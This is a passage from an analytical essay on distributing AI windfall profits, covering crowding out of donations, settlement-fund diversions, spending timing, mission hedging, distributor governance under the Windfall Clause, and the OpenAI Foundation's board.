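The effect of private gifts on public spending matters more to a windfall donor, but fewer studies have measured it. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) found no evidence in the tax returns of American non-profits that donations change government grants. The estimates in an earlier version suggested that donations displace grants, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is weak reassurance for a very large donor, because a government that overlooks an ordinary donation would still notice a billion dollars.

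Foreign aid for health is a closer comparison, since the sums are large and much of the money goes to governments. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government displaced 46 cents of its own health spending, with a range of 24 to 67 cents. They had no good data on where the freed money went. Batniji and Bendavid had earlier challenged the finding but retracted their essay because of errors in their model. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), they still doubt that displacement is always bad, and they cite a study which found that displaced aid did as much for economic growth and infant survival as aid that stayed in its sector.

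The newest estimate includes grants from the Gates Foundation. It comes from *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), which studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through a government rose by 1%, the government's own health spending was 0.026% lower the following year, both measured as shares of the economy. These governments spent about six times as much of their own money on health as they received in such aid, so at the sample's averages the loss is roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid. In the model, about 70% of each change in spending carries over to the next year, so a permanent rise in aid would eventually displace about 50 cents of the government's own spending per dollar.

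That conversion is rough, and the underlying result is fragile, because it disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person. They did not find that aid sent through charities and companies displaced government spending.

If a distributor gives to a government without conditions, between 15 and 50 cents of each dollar will probably go to other purposes. The distributor can reduce that amount by paying for something new. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are more likely to withdraw their own money when aid pays for work they already fund than when it extends that work.

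### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998, America's largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. *States Use of Master Settlement Agreement Payments*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the expected payments at $206 billion over the first 25 years. The agreement lets states use the money for any purpose, though many people assumed that much of it would go towards reducing smoking.

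The US Government Accountability Office found that between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, states allocated 30% of their tobacco settlement money to health care and 22.9%, or $12.8 billion, to budget shortfalls. It put the share for shortfalls at about 44% in fiscal year 2004. Some states had sold their rights to future payments for cash up front, and in 2005 the states expected to use 23% of that year's payments to service the resulting debt.

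Little has changed since. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, states will collect $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in fiscal year 2026 and spend $728.6 million of it (3.4%) on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That is less than a quarter of the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend, and The Center Square reports that only Maine spends its recommended amount. Kentucky received $94.4 million from the settlement and set none of it aside specifically for tobacco prevention, according to lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

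Even the 3.4% may overstate what the money added to tobacco control, because states might have paid for some of these programmes anyway.

The settlement still reduced smoking, mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. The companies' payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so the payments work much like a tax, and the companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack soon after signing. A donation out of profits doesn't reduce use of a product by raising its price.

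One part of the settlement money was spent as intended. The agreement created a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, to discourage young people from smoking, and its money never passed through a state treasury. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that its advertising accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002. But most of its settlement income stopped after 2003, because further payments depended on the companies keeping 99.05% of the cigarette market, and they lost sales to smaller rivals. A clause that pays out only above a profit threshold could also cut off funding for a good programme if its formula is badly chosen.

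### The opioid settlements

The states had learned from their experience with tobacco when they sued over opioids, the painkillers behind an epidemic of addiction and overdose. Since 2021, drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay state and local governments more than $50 billion, much of it over as long as 18 years. The largest agreements require governments to spend at least 85% of the money on remedies for the epidemic, and list approved uses such as addiction treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

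The reporting rules are much weaker. The main national agreements require governments to report only what they spend on other things, so a county that files no report appears to have spent everything properly. Some states publish all their spending, and others publish very little. KFF Health News and its research partners had to assemble records from across the country to trace the more than $6 billion that arrived in 2022 and 2023. They found governments had spent or committed about a third of it and saved about another third, but there was no public record of what happened to much of the rest.

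Reporters and auditors have found several diversions of opioid settlement money. Greene County, Tennessee, put $2.4 million towards its debts. In 2025 New Jersey's legislature gave $45 million to hospital systems facing federal cuts. The state's comptroller also found that the town of Irvington had spent more than $600,000 on concerts, which the town defended as a way to raise awareness of opioids.

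Scott County, Indiana, used more than $250,000 of opioid settlement money to pay its health director and ambulance staff, whom it already employed. It then spent some of the freed money on an ambulance and kept some as a reserve. A list of approved uses can rule out unrelated purchases, but preventing this kind of substitution, which officials call supplantation, requires a rule about the government's own spending. The main national opioid settlements have no general ban on supplantation, though some states have added one, as some did earlier for their tobacco settlement money.

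The tobacco settlement is only partly comparable to a voluntary donation. States had already paid for smokers' hospital care, so they could reasonably treat the tobacco money as a refund. A donor isn't repaying the government for anything, and can give to a charity instead, or pay in instalments and stop if the government cuts its own spending on the same work. But a donor who gives a government unrestricted money should expect much the same result as the tobacco settlement.

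### Work that an AI developer would have paid for

Companies can substitute donated money for their own just as counties can. A developer about to release a model has good reasons to test it. Customers want to know it is safe, a scandal would be expensive, and the European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a charity pays for those tests, the developer saves money and the model is no safer.

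The OpenAI Foundation has to be especially careful here, because it owns about 26% of OpenAI. Suppose it spent $10 million on tests that the company would otherwise have bought. Ignoring tax, about $2.6 million of the company's saving would belong to the Foundation and $7.4 million to the other shareholders, including Microsoft.

A gift adds less when the developer already has a strong reason to do the work. No AI company was going to stockpile masks for nurses or fix a rural hospital's software, so gifts for those purposes probably add a lot. Research that every developer can use falls in between, since each company would like a rival to pay for it. Independent testing is harder to classify. A developer might be willing to hire the testers, but testers who rely on its fees may hesitate to embarrass it. A grant could therefore make the results more trustworthy even if it paid for no additional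 tests.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project came on top of its own safety research or replaced some of it. A company that wants credit for such gifts should publish its annual safety spending, including staff and computing, and define it the same way every year. If its donations rise by $50 million while its own safety spending falls by the same amount, the total spent on safety hasn't changed.

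People who have done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing a Windfall Clause could have this effect on a company, but think the clause would still be worth having.

### Pledges in place of taxes

In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had grown rich by mining uranium in the Congo for the atomic bomb, feared criticism and nationalisation. It offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

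O'Keefe and colleagues present this story as a precedent for the clause, which they hope would protect a company from heavy taxes or seizure. They argue that companies have a reason to sign because, to the extent that a pledge merely replaces such a tax, it earns goodwill at no extra cost. But to that same extent, the public gets no extra money.

*The Windfall Clause* does not propose the clause as a substitute for taxation, and a private contract couldn't stop a government from taxing the company anyway. The paper tentatively suggests that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace a signatory's obligation, while a poorly designed national tax should not. Nobody could define in advance which taxes would qualify, so it suggests that an independent body might rule on a signatory's request to be released.

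Some replacement would happen automatically. American companies can currently deduct from their taxable income the part of their gifts that falls between 1% and 10% of that income. If today's rules applied to the company in the 2060 example and all its profit were taxable in the United States, it could deduct about $438 billion of its $488 billion donation. At the 21% federal rate, it would pay $92 billion less tax, so the Treasury would in effect fund almost a fifth of the gift.

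A pledge could also weaken support for new laws. In survey experiments, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) found that modest voluntary environmental action by companies reduced support for stricter regulation among citizens, activists and officials. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI pledges.

The main objection to a pledge that replaces a tax is that it lets private parties make public choices. Voters can remove a government that spends taxes badly, but they can't remove a company or the distributor it chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that decisions by democratic institutions are often more legitimate, and that the clause shares out the profits of advanced AI while leaving private owners in control of the technology.

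Their best reply is that pledged money can be spent in other countries. A country that hosts a successful AI company would spend most of the tax revenue on its own citizens, and many other countries couldn't tax the company at all. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe calls this one of the main reasons he prefers the clause to ordinary corporate taxes. He adds that only a few companies would need to be persuaded.

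This reply can hold even if the pledge adds no money. Suppose the $488 billion replaces an equal American tax. The tax would have been worth about $1,300 to each of 370 million Americans, while the donation gives $49 to each of 10 billion people. If every doubling of income is worth the same, the benefit to 800 million people living on $500 a year would alone be more than four times the benefit to all those Americans, even if the Americans lived on only $30,000 a year each. However, Americans would lose their say over how the $488 billion is spent.

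But the reply works only if the money goes abroad. The OpenAI Foundation's first community grants all went to American organisations, and so did its support for RAISE US. International reach therefore can't justify accepting those grants in place of taxes, whatever their other merits.

### Pledges in place of liability

Liability, the legal duty to pay for damage one has caused, gives a company a reason to prevent the damage. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, a developer that had to pay for the harm would install it. A pledge to donate a share of profits would give the developer no reason to do so, because reducing the harm would not reduce the amount it had pledged.

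O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the clause would make companies bear some of the costs they impose on others. It would do so only loosely, because the payment depends on a company's earnings rather than the harm it causes. A careful, very profitable company would owe far more than a reckless one that broke even. A pledge should therefore not limit people's right to sue, and a court shouldn't reduce the damages a company owes because it has donated money elsewhere.

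### How to estimate additionality

The simplest safeguard is a budget baseline. Before giving to a state's job-search programme, the donor records what the state has spent on it over the past three years, adjusts for inflation, and reduces the gift by a dollar for every dollar the state's spending falls below that level. This would have detected the $400 million cut, but it wouldn't detect a state that cancels a planned increase from $100 million to $130 million a year because of the gift. To detect that, an evaluator has to compare the state with similar states that got no gift. The baseline also needs an exception for recessions, or the donor will reduce the gift when people most need help.

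Under a matching condition, the donor pays a dollar for each dollar the government adds above the baseline. This rewards increases as well as punishing cuts, but rich states can match more easily than poor ones, and a state that was going to spend more anyway receives the match without changing its plans. The match may not have to be generous. Karlan and List (2007) wrote to 50,000 past supporters of an American non-profit and found that offering to match their gifts raised more money, but offering $3 for each dollar worked no better than offering $1. Governments may respond differently, though the result bears directly on Anthropic's promise to match its employees' gifts.

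A funder that scores its applicants can compare those it funded with those it narrowly rejected. Andreoni, Payne and Smith did this with more than 5,000 applications to Britain's National Lottery for grants of over £60,000, as NBER describes. A panel of citizens scored the applications and then met in public to choose the winners, so some charities lost to others with slightly lower scores. The winners' total income rose compared with similar charities that lost, and the gain lasted well beyond the year of the award. The grants seemed to attract other money, especially to charities with incomes below £1 million a year.

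If a $1 million grant leaves the winners with $700,000 more than applicants that narrowly missed out, other funders have withdrawn $300,000. If the gap is $1.2 million, the grant has attracted another $200,000. But some of that $200,000 may have come from donors who would otherwise have supported the unsuccessful applicants, so the evaluator should also check whether those applicants' income fell.

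Most American charities have to make their tax returns public, so the OpenAI Foundation could run this comparison on its community grants cheaply if it kept rejected applicants' scores.

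## When to spend, and how much each use can absorb

A donation can come too late even if it pays for something nobody else would have funded. In the 2060 example, a worker who loses her job to AI in 2030 would wait thirty years for any help from the company's $488 billion, and a payment in 2060 cannot prevent an accident in 2035.

### Harm before profit

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that AI could cause unemployment and other turbulence without producing a windfall, and that the clause may cover only a small portion of the expected turbulence. Competition makes this more likely, because companies that split the profits among many rivals would each owe little under the schedule.

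The small payments due below the windfall threshold would arrive earlier. O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to continue for a while because profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the zero-rate band to the 20% band. But with world output at $120 trillion, a company would owe at most $10.8 billion a year before reaching the threshold. Payments would start at $120 billion in annual profit, and OpenAI expects only $105 billion in revenue in 2027, according to the report relayed by CNA.

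### Getting the money sooner

A distributor could borrow against the pledge, but lenders would want a large repayment to cover the risk that no windfall comes. Suppose a signatory has a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, and lenders want an average return of 10% a year. To borrow $1 billion in 2026, the distributor would have to promise to repay about $2.6 trillion in 2060 if the windfall came, which is more than five years of payments under the pledge. At a 10% chance, the promised repayment would be about $255 billion.

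Borrowing works much better when the money to repay the loan is nearly certain to arrive. Since 2006 the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has sold bonds backed by governments' long-term pledges and spent the proceeds on vaccines. The Ford Foundation, which already had a large endowment, borrowed $1 billion in 2020 to make more grants during the pandemic. A foundation could also borrow against AI shares, but if the shares fell, its lenders might demand repayment when it had the least money.

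Companies can give shares long before they make a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues also find payments based on a company's market value promising, since that value is hard to push down without upsetting shareholders. They note that a company might then owe money in a year without profits. This is an advantage for early prevention, and the company could pay in new shares to save cash. A company worth $1 trillion could raise about $1 billion by issuing new shares equal to 0.1% of its value.

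Some gifts of shares take as long to arrive as money from a Windfall Clause. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation's right to additional shares takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion when it set this condition, so the Foundation would get the shares around 2040, and only if OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in history.

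Payments could instead depend on signs of harm. A fund might pay out when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, a rule economists use to spot recessions. This would get money to workers quickly, but the fund would also pay out in recessions that had nothing to do with AI. The harm with the best evidence so far is that some firms stopped hiring young people into jobs exposed to AI. The fund would have paid nothing for this, because it did not visibly raise unemployment.

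The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a trigger can release money too late or not at all. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017, and investors could lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because it didn't cause enough deaths in a second country. They paid out for COVID-19 only in spring 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

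Holding money until a preset trigger is met can also work well. In July 2020, when forecasters expected severe floods in Bangladesh, the United Nations sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

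A trigger determines when to release money, but someone still has to set the money aside. Early gifts of shares are therefore the best of these options for preventing accidents. For job losses, a distributor could sell some of the shares, keep the cash and release it when hiring in exposed occupations falls below an agreed level.

### What each field could use

A field can receive more money than it can use well, even when the money arrives on time. Its absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend before each further dollar achieves much less. The table compares recent yearly spending with $1 billion, about what the OpenAI Foundation promised for its first year, and with the $488 billion in the 2060 example.

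| Field | Recent yearly spending | $1 billion compared with this | $488 billion compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable funding for AI safety | roughly $150 million | about 7 times | about 3,300 times |
| US federal services for displaced workers | about $1.4 billion | about 70% | about 350 times |
| Development aid from governments | about $210 billion | about 0.5% | about 2.3 times |

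The safety figure is a rough estimate for the mid-2020s and leaves out AI developers' own spending, which they don't publish. The figure for displaced workers covers the main federal job-search and training programme but not unemployment benefits. Aid was about $210 billion in 2024, and the OECD expected it to fall in 2025. The $488 billion is in 2010 dollars, so the last column would be almost 50% larger in today's money.

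Safety research would run out of experienced people before it ran out of money. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 million a year. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for 5,000 people for a year, and $488 billion would pay for 2.4 million. A donor who tried to spend that much would mostly raise salaries and hire people whom nobody was available to train. Computing power can absorb more money, but people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results.

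Services for displaced workers can grow faster, since an agency can train a caseworker in months. Sectoral training is harder to expand because it needs instructors and employers with vacancies.

Cash transfers to very poor people can absorb the most money, but not an unlimited amount. If 800 million people live on $500 a year each, their combined income is $400 billion a year, so $488 billion would more than double it. The Kenyan trial found almost no rise in prices, but its payments equaled about 16% of the villages' output, so we can infer little from it about what would happen to prices if incomes doubled.

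Having too few staff can also limit how fast a funder spends. OpenAI's nonprofit cut its spending from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it set up the business, WTOP News reported. In March 2026 it was still looking for an executive director, and the board planned to keep hiring all year, according to Observer. Its first community grants averaged about $195,000, so giving away $1 billion at that size would take more than 5,000 grants. Larger grants would reduce the work, but only if the nonprofit could find enough organisations able to manage them.

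### How to divide a budget

A simple model shows how a distributor might split its money among three uses. Suppose, as with income in the earlier model, that each doubling of the money spent on a use brings the same extra benefit, and that each use has a weight for how large that benefit is:

total benefit = w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + w₃ ln(x₃)

Here x is the money spent on a use, w is its weight, and ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar spent on a use adds a benefit of w/x. The distributor should move money to uses where the next dollar does more good, until it does equal good everywhere. This happens when each use's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight.

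Suppose a distributor has $1 billion and assigns weights of 5 to safety research, 3 to displaced workers and 2 to cash for very poor people. These weights are invented, and the one for safety research would be a guess in any real budget. Suppose also that safety research can use only $200 million because it has so few trained people.

| Use | Weight | Best budget without a shortage | Best budget with the shortage |
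|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 5 | $500 million | $200 million |
| Displaced workers | 3 | $300 million | $480 million |
| Cash for very poor people | 2 | $200 million | $320 million |

The other two uses split the remaining $800 million in proportion to their weights. Safety research could still be the best place for more money if it had more people, because its next dollar would add 5/200, four times the 3/480 added by the next dollar for displaced workers. The distributor should therefore be willing to spend up to $3 on training for each extra dollar that the training lets safety research use, even if the new capacity lasts only a year.

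A shortage of people changes the best split because the shortage gets worse as spending grows. If safety research instead wasted half of every dollar, the logarithm would fall by the same amount at every level of spending, and the best share would still be half the budget.

The model should also include other people's spending, since a dollar does more in a field where few others give. Suppose the weights apply to total spending in the three fields of the earlier table, with development aid in place of cash. The whole $1 billion should then go to safety research, because even afterwards another dollar there would do about twice as much good as a dollar for displaced workers. With $488 billion, the same formula would give safety research about $306 billion a year, enough to hire 1.5 million researchers. Nobody should follow the formula that far, because the logarithm is a reasonable guide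 when spending doubles or triples, but not when it grows two-thousandfold.

### Spending now or investing

A distributor that can't spend its money well this year can invest it. At 5% a year above inflation, $1 becomes $2.65 in 20 years. But suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that the disaster the money is meant to prevent happens or becomes impossible to prevent. There would be only a 36% chance that money for prevention would still be useful after 20 years, so the invested dollar would buy, on average, about as much prevention as 95 cents today. If the yearly chance were 10%, the dollar would buy only 32 cents' worth.

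If AI agents cut every $100 of a safety project's cost to $42, as in the earlier example, each dollar would buy 2.4 times as much research. Waiting would then be worthwhile unless the chance of being too late was above 58%. But a funder that trains nobody now will have few experienced people to hire later.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a reason not to discount later benefits as a company would. At the 10% discount rate in their example, preventing $1 billion of harm in 2060 is worth only $39 million today. Shareholders may reasonably discount future costs this way, but if a few people gain lasting control over society, the damage is about as bad whether it starts in 2030 or 2060.

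Funders have more reason to save money meant for displaced workers, since nobody yet knows how many people will need support. People close to OpenAI disagree about the urgency. In May 2026 Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to." That same week, Sam Altman called fears of a "jobs apocalypse" overblown, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). A funder can start running trials before this is settled. If a $50 million trial made a later $5 billion programme 10% more effective, it would be worth ten times its cost.

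### Norway's oil fund

Norway's government has saved far more than any charity by putting its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. It uses part of the fund to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. The fund held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about it, and has roughly doubled since.

Under a rule from 2001, Norway's government can spend only its oil fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. It first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. It can spend more in a recession, as it did during the pandemic, and less in a boom. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its value for future generations.

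Spending 3% of the OpenAI Foundation's end-2025 assets each year would come to about $5 billion a year. But Norway's estimate is for a fund that owns small stakes in thousands of companies, and nobody can make a similar forecast for one unlisted company. Preserving the money for ever may also be the wrong aim. At a 3% return, $100 billion could pay out $3 billion a year for ever or $6.7 billion a year for 20 years. If AI causes most of its disruption in those 20 years, the larger payments would do more good.

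### Whether the law sets a minimum

American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of the value of their investments each year on grants and other charitable work. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the shortfall. For assets of $167 billion, that is more than $8 billion a year in required spending, about eight times what the OpenAI Foundation promised for its first year.

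The rule doesn't appear to apply to the OpenAI Foundation. According to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation "is not private", and public charities generally have no minimum payout. So the Foundation could keep nearly all of its shares for decades.

OpenAI's nonprofit could lose its status as a public charity and become a private foundation. Many public charities keep their status by getting enough of their support from the public or from governments. The nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News, so large dividends from OpenAI could make that requirement harder to meet. As a private foundation, it would probably have to sell some of its OpenAI shares, because private foundations generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

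A 5% minimum would stop the Foundation from holding its money indefinitely, but it could force it to spend faster than it can find good projects. A funder could avoid both problems by publishing its own spending plan, with a minimum that rises as it hires staff and finds organisations to fund.

### Profiting from the problem

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a funder works on gets worse, so that the funder has more money when it needs more. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued for this in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). For example, a charity that treats lung disease might hold tobacco shares, because if people smoke more, its income and its number of patients will both rise.

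AI shares could work this way for job losses. Suppose AI is equally likely to displace many workers or few, and a dollar of support brings four units of benefit if many are displaced and one if few are. The table compares three ways to invest $100, all with the same average return.

| Investment | Value if AI displaces many | Value if AI displaces few | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad fund | $100 | $100 | 250 units |
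| AI shares that rise with job losses | $180 | $20 | 370 units |
| AI shares that fall with job losses | $20 | $180 | 130 units |

The hedge raises the average benefit by almost half if the shares rise with job losses, but cuts it by almost half if they fall instead. Holding shares in only one company is risky because its rivals' systems may be the ones that replace workers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Shares in many AI developers and chip makers would be a safer hedge.

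AI shares are a poor hedge against AI accidents. A serious accident could bring lawsuits and strict new laws, and the shares would fall just as the victims needed help. A funder also needs money for prevention before an accident happens, so it should keep its safety budget for the next few years in cash or bonds.

The larger problem is that a funder that owns AI shares loses money when its own work slows AI companies down. If independent tests delayed a model and OpenAI's shares fell by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, more than it promised to spend in its first year. In January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). So nearly all the people who decide whether to fund such tests are also responsible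 for the business the tests could hurt.

Selling part of the stake each year, on a schedule fixed in advance, would reduce the conflict. If the Foundation put some of the proceeds into a broad range of AI companies, it would keep some protection against job losses. Norway made a similar choice in 2019, when it decided its oil fund should sell its shares in companies that mainly explore for and produce oil, because the country already depended heavily on oil prices.

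## Who decides and who checks the results

Selling shares on a fixed schedule gives a distributor cash, but someone still has to decide how to spend it, and someone else should check whether the spending worked. The Windfall Clause leaves both jobs to a body that does not yet exist. The OpenAI Foundation already has to do both, and most of its board members also oversee the company that funds it.

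### What a distributor needs

O'Keefe and colleagues set four requirements for a distributor. It should be effective, meaning it achieves its goals without wasting money. It should be accountable, so that powerful people can't use the money for their own ends. It should be legitimate, which they take to mean that everyone has some voice, since the money is for everyone. And AI companies have to accept it, because signing is voluntary.

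O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to meet each requirement. To make the managers accountable, the distributor could require two people to approve every payment, publish its reasons for major decisions and reward whistleblowers. For legitimacy, it could hold elections for some of its managers or let ordinary people challenge them in court. Companies might be more willing to sign if the distributor publicised their pledges or gave them some influence over the spending. They accept that these aims sometimes conflict.

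### Three distributors with $100 million each

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics that would fund only highly cost-effective projects. The Windfall Trust would hold money for all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries. The AI for Good Fund would pay teams called pods to work on the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger. Each pod would have to use AI or deal with its effects. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share seats on the body overseeing the pods.

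Suppose each distributor has $100 million to spend this year. The table shows what each might do, assuming that saving a life costs $5,000 through malaria prevention, the figure used earlier, and $20,000 through the AI tool, a figure invented for this example.

| Distributor | Likely choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert fund | Malaria prevention in a few poor countries | 20,000 lives saved |
| Trust for everyone | Invest the money, because an equal split would be about 1.2 cents each | No payments for decades |
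| AI for Good Fund | A tool that reads chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist | 5,000 lives saved |

If the trust grew 5% a year above inflation, it could pay everyone one dollar after about 90 years. Its trustees could instead buy something that helps all the beneficiaries, but they would then have to choose among causes much as the experts do, and with less expertise.

The expert fund does best on effectiveness and worst on legitimacy, because most of the world's people would get nothing and have no say. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could guarantee every country some money, perhaps in proportion to population. If the fund set aside $40 million for this, and saving a life with that money cost ten times as much as with the rest, it would save 12,800 lives instead of 20,000. That is a large loss in exchange for consent, and it would be justified only if the fund would otherwise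 have more than a 36% chance of losing the money, for example because a government seized it.

Rules against corruption also have drawbacks. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that managers should not approve grants that mainly benefit their own country, which would stop a Nigerian malaria specialist from approving a grant for malaria work in Nigeria, even if that is the work she understands best. They also suggest secret votes, which make managers harder to bribe or threaten but hide who supported a bad grant.

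Companies would probably like the AI for Good Fund best, since its projects would advertise what AI can do. Its pods might also need to buy AI services from the company that gave the money. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would look bad, so they suggest letting the company donate the services and subtract their value from what it owes, though they admit the two arrangements are economically equivalent. As a safeguard, they would let a company give services only when a pod asked for them. Somebody independent would still have to set the price.

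O'Keefe and colleagues also propose paying the expert fund's managers bonuses based on the years of healthy life that their grants produce per dollar. An independent auditor, paid under the clause, would make the estimates. A manager could raise her average by funding one excellent project and leaving the rest of the money unspent, so they suggest comparing managers on their best million dollars of grants, then on their second-best million, and so on. But the bonuses would cover only the past two years, which would push managers away from safety research and towards projects with quick results.

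### Outsiders with a right to sue

In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. Few voters would reward one for policing a fund that helps people abroad. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that a charity's charter should give an outside party, a "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they fail to advance the charity's purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest contract plaintiffs for the expert fund and for the body that oversees the AI for Good Fund.

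Suppose the expert fund's managers spend the $100 million on a concert hall in a city where several of them live. The contract plaintiff could examine the accounts, ask for an explanation and take the managers to court. But if the charter's only purpose is to "benefit humanity", the managers can reply that music benefits humanity. The plaintiff's case would be much stronger if the charter required an independent estimate of cost-effectiveness before every grant above $10 million and the managers had never asked for one.

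If the managers can dismiss the plaintiff, the plaintiff may go easy on them. A plaintiff who keeps a share of any money recovered may also sue over minor matters. Paying the plaintiff a fixed fee, for a term the managers can't cut short, would reduce both problems.

### How the choice of causes affects who signs

A company may refuse to pledge money if it dislikes how the distributor would spend it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this with a model of companies racing to build a transformative AI system. Each company chooses how much safety to build in, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner gets a payoff of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0.

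Donation enmity measures how much a company would mind the prize going to the chosen causes, on a scale from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A company with a donation enmity of 0.4 values a dollar given to those causes at 60 cents. Enmity between companies measures how much a company would mind a rival winning, on the same scale.

In the base case there are two companies, each of which finds a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. Both know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a clause, they cut safety to get ahead, and the average risk of disaster is about 23%. A company's average payoff is:

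0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

The 0.77 is the average chance of avoiding disaster. The bracket averages the value of winning and the value of losing, since each company is equally likely to win.

If both companies pledge the whole prize, the winner and loser get the same thing, a donation to the chosen causes, so neither gains by cutting safety and the risk falls to zero. Each company's payoff is then 1 minus its donation enmity, compared with 0.58 without the pledge, so signing is worthwhile if donation enmity is below about 0.42, which Bova and colleagues round to 0.4. For a company with a donation enmity of 0.2, signing would raise the payoff to 0.8. If the distributor planned to fund causes that the company opposed, and its donation enmity rose to 0.6, its payoff from signing would be only 0.4 and it would refuse.

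A more dangerous race, such as one with more companies, raises the limit because the companies have more to gain from avoiding a disaster.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that companies trust the winner to pay. The model can't show what any real company's donation enmity is, and nobody seems to have measured it. The result is also for a pledge of the whole prize, while under the schedule of O'Keefe and colleagues, the company in the 2060 example gives about 10% of its profit. With a donation enmity of 0.3, a 10% pledge in the same model lowers the risk only from about 23% to about 21%.

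Bova and colleagues also argue that companies would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, which I think is too optimistic. In their base case, the leader has a 56% chance of being far enough ahead to win in complete safety without any clause, and such a leader would be better off escaping its pledge.

The model still gives a distributor a reason to ask companies what they would be happy to fund. Companies could use their answers to keep money away from work that threatens them, such as independent tests of their products.

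### Who controls the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's first reorganisation plan, announced in December 2024, would have left a separate nonprofit that funded good causes and had no explicit connection with AI safety, according to Not for Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the transaction for more than a year and announced in October 2025 that she would not object to a revised version (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before, the nonprofit keeps control of the company.

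That control comes mainly from the Foundation's exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors. According to a legal summary by Mondaq, the company must also put public safety and security ahead of its shareholders' interests and notify the attorney general before any major change in governance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two board members who did not also sit on the company's board.

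The Foundation met that deadline by about six weeks when Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published that autumn, counts 11 directors, all of whom sit on both boards except Christiano and the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY Mellon, had joined both boards in July as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Vince chairs the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

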